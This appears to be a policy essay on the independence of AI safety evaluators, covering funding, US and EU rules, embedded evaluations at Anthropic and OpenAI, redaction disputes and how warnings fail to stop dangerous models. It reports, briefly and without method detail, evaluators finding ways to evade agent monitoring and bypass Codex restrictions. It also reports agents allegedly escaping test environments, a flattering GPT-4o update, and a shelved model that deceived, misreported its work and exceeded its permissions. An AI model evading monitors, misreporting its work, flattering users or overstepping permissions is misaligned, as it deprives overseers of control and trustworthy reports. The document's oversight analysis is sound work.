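When a government funds evaluators from taxes, they don't depend on money from the company they assess. An AI company can't cut the budget of the British AI Security Institute, for example, but ministers can, and they may want AI companies to build data centres in their country. A government may also dislike bad news about an industry it is promoting. CNBC reported that President Trump intended to leave AI companies alone because he didn't want to impede the industry's growth. Under such a president, an evaluator might find private donations less risky than government funding.

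A pooled levy would take money from AI companies without letting them decide who gets it. Suppose a law makes the companies pay into a fund each year, and a separate body chooses evaluators and pays them from it. An evaluator who reports a serious danger at the largest contributor loses no income, because that company can't withhold its payment or reject the evaluator.

A voluntary fund would work much less well. The largest company could leave and take away 40% of the budget, so one harsh report could reduce every evaluator's funding. Evaluators might then press each other to keep that company happy. Even a compulsory fund could fail if the companies had seats on the body that chooses evaluators, or if they lobbied together for a smaller levy. These problems are less serious than those created by a fee from the assessed company, because the companies would have to act together or through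 politics.

Under a similar arrangement in American accounting, listed companies pay a levy to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a comparable body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. This would make lenient evaluation riskier, as the unannounced checks did in Gujarat, but would not by itself stop the assessed company from paying the evaluator.

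### What the standards and laws require

Most rules written so far deal with who counts as an independent evaluator, and few change who pays. The table compares the main rules. Its entries for American laws and bills come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| | Test of independence | Who pays | Binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Enough access, computing and time, and control over methods and conclusions | Left open | No | 2025 |
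| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and a waiting period between industry and audit jobs | Usually the company, until someone finds a better model | No | None |
| EU code of practice | Qualified, independent outside evaluators | Usually the company | On companies that sign it | August 2025 |
| California's SB 813 | Evaluators show a state agency that they are independent | Whoever hires them | Companies need not hire anyone | Evaluators need state designation by 2028 |
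| California's AB 1405 | Registration with the state | Whoever hires them | On AI auditors | 2029 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A qualified, independent third party | The company | On large developers | 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | A licence through the Department of Commerce | Probably the company | Only if Congress passes it | None |

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, applies to a particular evaluation, not to the evaluator's finances. Adan and colleagues describe its main conditions as access to the model, computing, time, and freedom to decide how to test and what to conclude. These conditions are useful regardless of who pays, because an evaluator with two days to examine a model can't do much, even if her income is independent. But an evaluator could meet all of them while hoping for another contract from the company that hired her.

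Brundage and colleagues propose stricter financial rules. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, and the terms of engagement would be standardised so that companies can't shop around for favourable ones. People would also have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. A waiting period might have helped in the case of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, because she would have known that she couldn't start soon. But companies would still pay their evaluators under these rules. Staff of METR and Apollo Research contributed to the proposal, so evaluators helped write rules for their own profession.

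The European code has more force than a voluntary standard, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company doesn't need them for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed properly, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter quite a lot because the field is so small. The code creates demand for outside evaluations, but evaluators still depend on companies to choose them.

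California's SB 813 works mainly like a professional licence. An organisation that wants to call itself an independent verification organisation has to show a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. The law's effect will depend on what the agency accepts as independence. If the agency refused to designate organisations that do other business with AI companies, it might exclude Accenture. If it only asked organisations to list their ties, the law would mostly be a system of disclosure. Under either rule, an AI company could still choose not to hire an evaluator.

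Illinois, by contrast, will require audits of large developers from 2028, so they won't be able to avoid a strict auditor by having no audit. They can still hire a less strict one, as the plants could under Gujarat's old rules. Illinois may do better, since AI companies face more public scrutiny than textile plants, but its law gives evaluators the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had.

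The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine licences with compulsory assessments of large developers every six months. Licences would help if the government withdrew them for bad work, though a similar threat did little in Gujarat. If the developer pays, such frequent assessments could make the evaluator more dependent on it. At $2 million per assessment, a firm that kept a client for five years would earn $20 million, compared with $10 million if the assessments were annual.

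Two smaller American measures come closer to separating evaluators from AI companies. Connecticut's HB 5222 allows the state to choose up to five expert organisations for a pilot in which they will assess AI systems against standards the state sets. If the state also assigned an evaluator to each system and paid for the work, an AI company would have very little financial influence over the result. Ohio's HB 628, which is still a bill, would offer a voluntary licence only to organisations that can demonstrate independence from the AI industry.

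None of the measures in the table would stop an evaluator's income from depending on the company it assesses. AEF-1 and the proposals from Brundage and colleagues mainly make that dependence visible or reduce its influence, while the licensing laws may exclude the worst conflicts. METR has gone further than any of them by refusing the companies' money, but companies can decline to invite it. If a donation-funded evaluator did an Illinois audit, the company would pay no fee and could not avoid being audited. But a developer looking for an auditor in 2028 could still pass over METR and hire a firm that wanted its business.

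## Embedded evaluators and the company's control over access and publication

An evaluator who refuses a company's money still needs its permission to see an unreleased model, and a donor cannot grant that permission. The company decides whether to invite her again, what she may see, which employees she may talk to, and how much she may publish.

Each of these powers can lead to a wrong assessment. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back might tone down her report, as Imran did to win more work, or persuade herself that the findings weren't so bad, like Ruth. If a company invites only evaluators who rarely find anything, the problem is selection, as it was when Petra got her job. Limits on records and interviews can leave an evaluator, like Joel, drawing a reasonable conclusion from incomplete data. Limits on publication leave the reader with incomplete data instead, because the evaluator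 may know about a danger but not be free to explain it.

Choosing unselfish evaluators doesn't make them less dependent on the company for access. An evaluator who wants to prevent a catastrophe may think that examining the next model is the most useful thing she can do, so she has more to lose from being shut out than someone who mainly wants money and can earn it elsewhere.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

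METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw, in which changing a single setting made the software misclassify traffic from internal agents and so made it much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator who could only send the model questions from outside would probably have missed it.

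METR also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey Anthropic relied on was little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and how it divided up the questions.

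Three months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff about eleven weeks of access to its internal data. Anthropic evidently didn't shut METR out over the criticism, which counts against the idea that evaluators have to flatter a company to be invited back. But METR had only criticised an argument, and nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who asked it to halt a model.

### Six days at OpenAI

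According to Reuters, OpenAI and the researchers from METR and Redwood Research first planned two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the records of what the AI agents had done, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

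This is a case of restricted evidence, although the researchers did better than Joel because they realised something was missing and asked for it. The gap isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. A company in a crisis may have put its records together badly, and even complete records would have been too long to read in six days.

OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

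That statement is the best evidence in any of the 2026 cases that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. It suggests that the report was softened but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't say which decisions the worry affected or whether the final wording was milder than what they believed. They may have dropped only needlessly hostile phrases. But emphasis and tone can matter as much as the findings. A reader will take "the company's monitoring failed" more seriously than "we identified opportunities to improve monitoring", though both could describe the same facts.

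The researchers' motive resembles that of the altruistic evaluator who keeps quiet now to keep her influence for later, and it has the same weakness. They could only guess whether a harsh report would persuade companies to investigate the next break-in by themselves, which might leave the public knowing less in the long run. Because they were open about this motive, readers can at least allow for some softening.

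### A report that stayed inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a trial of embedded evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had OpenAI staff with them on site and worked on company devices that never left the building. They could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff.

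They found a trick that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the visit. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance. They had also agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much is missing. The evaluators seem to have reported fully to the company, so the restriction limited what the public could learn. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to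 be more transparent.

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that the evaluators should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they broadly supported the approach.

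Six days later, Anthropic explained that access comparable to an employee's would let embedded evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. But it added that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The evaluators tried to supply some in their public letter that week. Besides the financial conditions, they asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October. Protection from retaliation would be the hardest of these to enforce, because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting her back, which looks the same as an ordinary decision to try someone else.

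An evaluation published ten days after Amodei's promise followed the older practice. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 remotely before its release, and wrote a summary for the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model and its tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version, as METR disclosed above the text. Anthropic could therefore have softened the report, but METR's approval means its staff were at least willing to defend the result.

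### The dispute over editorial control

In October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by the 8th.

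Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. With evaluators it already knew, it said it had made clear that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publication decisions. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied that it sought to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally removed confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

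These accounts conflict less than they seem. Anthropic was describing its current talks, which could have changed since the 5th, and it openly kept a right of approval over newcomers. OpenAI could truthfully say it wasn't asking to approve whole reports and still have a lot of control over them. A contract Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the value of editorial independence depends on how much information counts as confidential. If a company can call the evidence for an alarming conclusion confidential, the evaluator may be left with a conclusion that nobody else can check.

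METR published its own proposals on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. As Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains, Anthropic was developing three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
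- Those at the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- Those at the third have similar rights to publish, and access like an employee's. METR is at this level.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a cut went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing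 so.

These terms limit the company's control over access and publication fairly well, since METR can see most of what it needs and publish what it concludes. They do less to limit the company's power to decide which evaluators come back. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the assessed company financially or operationally, but six people who use its office, equipment and internal systems do depend on it in some sense, whatever their contract allows them to write.

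### Evaluators on probation

SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is at Anthropic's first level, where it is reviewing what the August risk report said about chemical and biological weapons. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic has also been working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

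It makes sense to start newcomers at a lower level, because an evaluator who doesn't yet understand a company's systems could mistake a harmless test for a dangerous failure, or publish something that helps criminals. But the arrangement gives her the most to gain from pleasing the company when she has the least freedom to publish. If she writes a severe first report and isn't promoted, she won't know whether the report was the reason.

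Anthropic could reduce this problem by saying in advance how evaluators can earn more access. For instance, it could give an evaluator more access after six months if she has leaked nothing and corrected any factual errors, whatever she concluded. So far there is no sign that SecureBio has softened anything to gain more access, though it has a reason to be tempted.

### What readers lose when evidence is redacted

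METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value of access and the drawbacks of redaction. METR's staff examined data on unreleased models and interviewed employees, and so learned things an outsider could hardly have found out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that employees using its most capable internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive.

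Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for questions this important.

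McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their research, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He added that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

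His argument is plausible. Evidence about what speeds up AI research is useful both for judging the danger and for adding to it, so no redaction policy could have satisfied everyone. The argument also suits a company that was about to sell shares. But METR still published the uncomfortable conclusion that development had roughly doubled in speed while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. The redactions limited what readers could see, but they aren't evidence that METR's staff believed or wrote anything milder than they otherwise would have.

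Redaction also makes an evaluator's ties matter more, because readers have to take the evaluator's word for whatever they can't check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims clear enough for anyone to verify. An expert's signature can stand in for a lot of published evidence in a mature field, where experts agree on how to do the work, but AI evaluators don't have that agreement yet.

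### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By mid-November, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Two link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes that connection. All three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators.

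Without the full facts of each case, an outsider can't tell who is right, and both sides have an interest in their own version. The dismissals could restrict the evidence evaluators receive even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them. An engineer who has heard that talking to evaluators may get him fired will probably say less to them, whether or not the rumour is true. The evaluators would then hear fewer doubts and might sincerely conclude that the staff had few.

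### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Transluce, the only one not mentioned so far, is a research lab that evaluates AI models. The table draws on accounts of the agreements by ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and Mother Jones.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold some information |
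| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and its monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Vague terms, and work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

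Apollo published the most detail about its terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable.

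Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list, though they can suggest names for it. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way.

An engineer might mention to the evaluators over lunch that the monitoring software was switched off for a weekend in October. If the evaluators can find the gap in the logs, they can report it. If the October logs fall outside the agreed period, they have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, they can report that and explain how it limits their conclusions, but they presumably can't repeat what the engineer told them. An engineer who isn't on the approved list may never bring it up.

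In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess and to explain how any redactions affect its findings. This promise comes close to treating "insufficient evidence" as a finding, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. It is the best protection in the agreement, because the danger in Joel's case was that nobody knew anything was missing.

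Critics compared the agreements with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff's messaging system. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator and in many cases approve the individual members of its team. Apollo itself holds that a truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, including to records the developer might prefer to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

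OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, pointed out that the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners and useful questions, but thinks the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

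He seems right on both points. An employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would hardly think of himself as an ordinary employee. But a broken promise about access isn't evidence of a biased report, and Apollo could still assess four narrow claims with complete honesty. Even so, readers may remember only that independent evaluators spent four months at OpenAI and found little, and forget how many models, months and employees the agreement didn't cover.

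Goodfire's case is different because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The prospect of such a sale would be a strong financial tie, but Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence. Either way, Goodfire may help OpenAI build safer models, which is a different service from telling the public whether those models are safe.

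### Is closeness worth it?

Some limits on access are easy to justify. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its passwords for using public AI models, and that in May they had searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an AI company could still reasonably hesitate to send its most valuable secrets to a small nonprofit over the internet. Letting evaluators work on locked-down computers in the company's offices is safer for the company and can give the evaluators access to more material.

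Limits on access are therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding something, because a company protecting only its trade secrets would impose many of them too. The company's response when an evaluator asks for more information is better evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators receive any additional information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should tell them the reason. A company that repeatedly refuses without giving a reason, or forbids the evaluator to mention the refusal, deserves more suspicion than one that puts its model architecture off limits from the start.

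Embedding an evaluator in a company can improve an assessment even if it makes her somewhat more lenient. Suppose a company's systems have 100 dangerous faults. An evaluator working remotely finds 30 and reports them all. An embedded evaluator finds 75 but leaves out a third of them because she likes her hosts or wants to stay, so she reports 50. The public would be better off with the remote evaluator only if the embedded one left out more than 60% of what she found.

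That comparison may make embedding look better than it is. Readers who assume that the embedded evaluator reports everything she finds will think 25 faults remain unreported, when 50 do. She also probably won't leave out faults at random, since she will be most tempted to soften a finding that would stop a release. If one fault in the hundred could cause a catastrophe, the public might prefer the evaluator who is less likely to find it but certain to report it.

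A company could have an embedded team collect the evidence and a second group, who have never worked there and don't expect to, judge what it means. The second group would need to see the confidential material, so this arrangement wouldn't remove the risk of leaks. But it would separate the people who need to get along with the staff from those who decide how worried to be.

A company's power to end an assessment matters at least as much as its power over the wording of reports. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, as one way to reassure companies that fear for their reputations. Suppose ten companies agree to assessments and four turn out to have serious problems. If three of those four withdraw, only one of the seven published reports shows serious problems. The rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%, even though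 every evaluator was honest and no company changed a report. The remedy is to let companies withdraw only before they know the results, and to fix the date of the next assessment before the current one begins.

Stricter terms could also make companies less willing to take part. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits over evaluators' findings by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues warn that these risks could discourage well-intentioned companies from giving evaluators much access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had the same fear, and it influenced how they wrote their report.

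## Does the failure lie in the warning or in the response to it?

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators, California sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, they needed better monitoring or better judgement, but if they reported the signs and their managers carried on, better evaluators would have made no difference.

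Bonta's allegations suggest that OpenAI both missed warning signs and ignored them. He says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has tested either claim. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident openly and that every major AI developer has found the same problem.

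### The steps between a danger and a decision

Before a company stops a dangerous model, someone has to see evidence of the danger, judge it serious and report it, and then the company has to act. Joel failed at the first step through no fault of his own, because he never received the three strange test runs. Ruth misjudged the runs, and Imran judged them correctly but softened his report. A company can also read an accurate warning and release the model anyway.

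Suppose evaluators see evidence of danger in 90% of dangerous models. They judge 70% of those models to be dangerous, and clearly report 80% of the ones they judge dangerous. The company acts on half of the reports. It then stops about 25% of all dangerous models (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5). The table shows the effect of improving the judgement and the response.

| | Chance of correct judgement | Chance that the company acts | Dangerous models stopped |
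|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Better judgement | 95% | 50% | 34% |
| Better response | 70% | 90% | 45% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 62% |

With these invented numbers, improving the company's response helps more because it has more room to improve. But counting failures could easily lead to the opposite conclusion. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the evaluators see no evidence against 100, misjudge 270 and fail to report 126. The company ignores warnings about 252 and stops the other 252. An investigator who blamed each release on the first thing that went wrong would blame misjudgement most often.

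Yet if the evaluators had judged those 270 models correctly, they would have reported only 216 of them, and the company would have stopped 108 and still released the other 162. For those 162, it makes little sense to ask whether the failure lay with the evaluator or the company, because fixing either one alone might have changed nothing.

### How one step affects another

In the table, a change in one step doesn't affect the others, but in practice it probably would. An evaluator who expects her managers to ignore her has less reason to risk her job and friendships by reporting a danger. If the company started acting on 90% of reports instead of 50%, evaluators might report 95% of the dangers they recognised instead of 80%. The company would then stop 54% of dangerous models, compared with 45% if reporting stayed the same.

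A stronger response can also make judgement worse. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require stricter protections as models became more capable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he saw no plausible way to build the protections for the highest levels in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Finding that a model had reached one of those levels could therefore have halted much of the company's work. He says this seemed to put risk assessment at Anthropic under "distortive pressures".

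Evaluators paid entirely in cash would have felt much the same pressure, because the verdict threatened their employer's future as well as its share price. Suppose a rule makes the company act on 90% of reports, but evaluators who dread the consequences now recognise only 40% of the dangers they see evidence for. The company then stops 26% of dangerous models, only slightly more than the 25% it stopped without the rule.

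Karnofsky was defending a looser policy that he had helped to write, and his marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a large financial interest in the company. But his statement that its risk assessments were under pressure is fairly credible, because it is somewhat embarrassing for the company. The pressure doesn't show that any particular verdict was wrong, but it does suggest attaching smaller consequences to early signs of danger, such as a two-week delay for more tests. An evaluator then wouldn't have to choose between saying nothing and stopping the company.

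### How weak tests make bias worse

Anthropic originally hoped that its thresholds would help to create agreement about when AI had become dangerous. When it replaced the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that models had clearly approached some thresholds, but no one could say for certain whether they had crossed them. In biology, its main example, its models pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

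The same problem affected its judgements about automated research. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold based on fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Subjective assessments leave room for self-serving bias and softened reports, and they give a manager who wants to release the model a respectable reason to call a warning premature. Weak tests can therefore damage the last three steps at once. Suppose a better test made the evidence so clear that the same evaluators judged 95% of dangers correctly and reported 95% of those, and the same managers acted on 80% of the reports. The company would stop 65% of dangerous models, although nobody had become more honest or more independent. The real difference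 might be smaller, but treating better tests and better incentives as rival solutions would be a mistake.

Companies don't always resolve doubt about risk in their own favour, and their choice seems to depend a good deal on how burdensome caution would be. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse although it couldn't prove that the risk was high. The burden of doing so was reasonable. A pause that might last years would have been far more burdensome, and Anthropic decided that an ambiguous case for danger wasn't enough to justify one.

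### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the directors held no equity in the company, but many employees did and expected to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

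The OpenAI directors had not warned about a dangerous model when they dismissed Altman, so the staff revolt doesn't show people with money at stake rejecting such a warning from people with nothing to gain. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. The board also told the staff very little about its reasons, so employees could have objected out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs or a sincere belief that the directors had made a mistake. Their shares gave them another reason to object, and nobody can tell how much it mattered.

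The episode is better evidence about power than about bias. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff. This somewhat supports Greenblatt's worry that colleagues may not respect a costly decision by someone who doesn't share the cost, although the board might have kept more of its authority if it had explained itself better.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

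In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The results of its standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off.

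OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those doubts, but released it because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI put too much weight on the A/B test. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model would probably do well in such a test. A good score was about as likely with this fault as without it, so it shouldn't have made anyone much less worried.

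OpenAI was only partly to blame for ignoring the warning, because the warning was vague. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the testers didn't explicitly identify it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's checks before release tested for flattery. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and the company used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. A tester's bad feeling about the model had to be weighed against several good scores, and the tester had no clear category in which to record the problem.

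Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that pay influenced the testers. The account is the company's own, but its admission that managers overrode people who turned out to be right is credible. OpenAI promised afterwards that it would block a release because of observations like the testers', even if the A/B tests looked good. The fault was obvious within two days of the release, and the company restored the old version about a day after it began the rollback. It might not get the chance to correct its mistake with a model that did irreversible harm.

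### The model OpenAI shelved

All four steps apparently worked in OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company had planned to release the model in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers raised the alarm during internal tests, in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tried to use outside tools even when this was risky, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

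If the researchers held equity, as OpenAI's staff usually do, that didn't stop them from reporting the problem or the company from acting. This is good evidence against the view that an AI company will never give up a release for safety. But it was an easier case than the ones that worry Scholl. The researchers could compare the model with an older one, and the newer model did worse in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would have been angry with an assistant that exceeded its instructions and lied about its work.

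OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and the week before, it had announced a pause in training its best models on tasks that use outside tools. It might have treated the same test results differently a year earlier. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the danger from a model the company still has, as the attack showed.

The public is more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a warning that someone decided not to write. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies were often weeks or months late in disclosing that agents had escaped their restrictions, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had discovered the escapes. We therefore can't infer from one well-publicised success how often the steps work.

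### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, came close to the predefined response that Scholl wanted. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protections. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that no longer implied the company would pause.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge had never been absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A later version let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. The new policy keeps the existing protections and commits the company to some measures whatever its competitors do, but turns the more expensive ones into recommendations for the whole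 industry. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause if it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that stops alone will fall behind less careful ones. Karnofsky also thinks that a lone pause would mostly look like "crying wolf" while the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. Williams and Freund see more value in a pause, which they think would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have led others to act. This extends the argument for costly signals from an evaluator with shares to a whole company. Even so, Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept.

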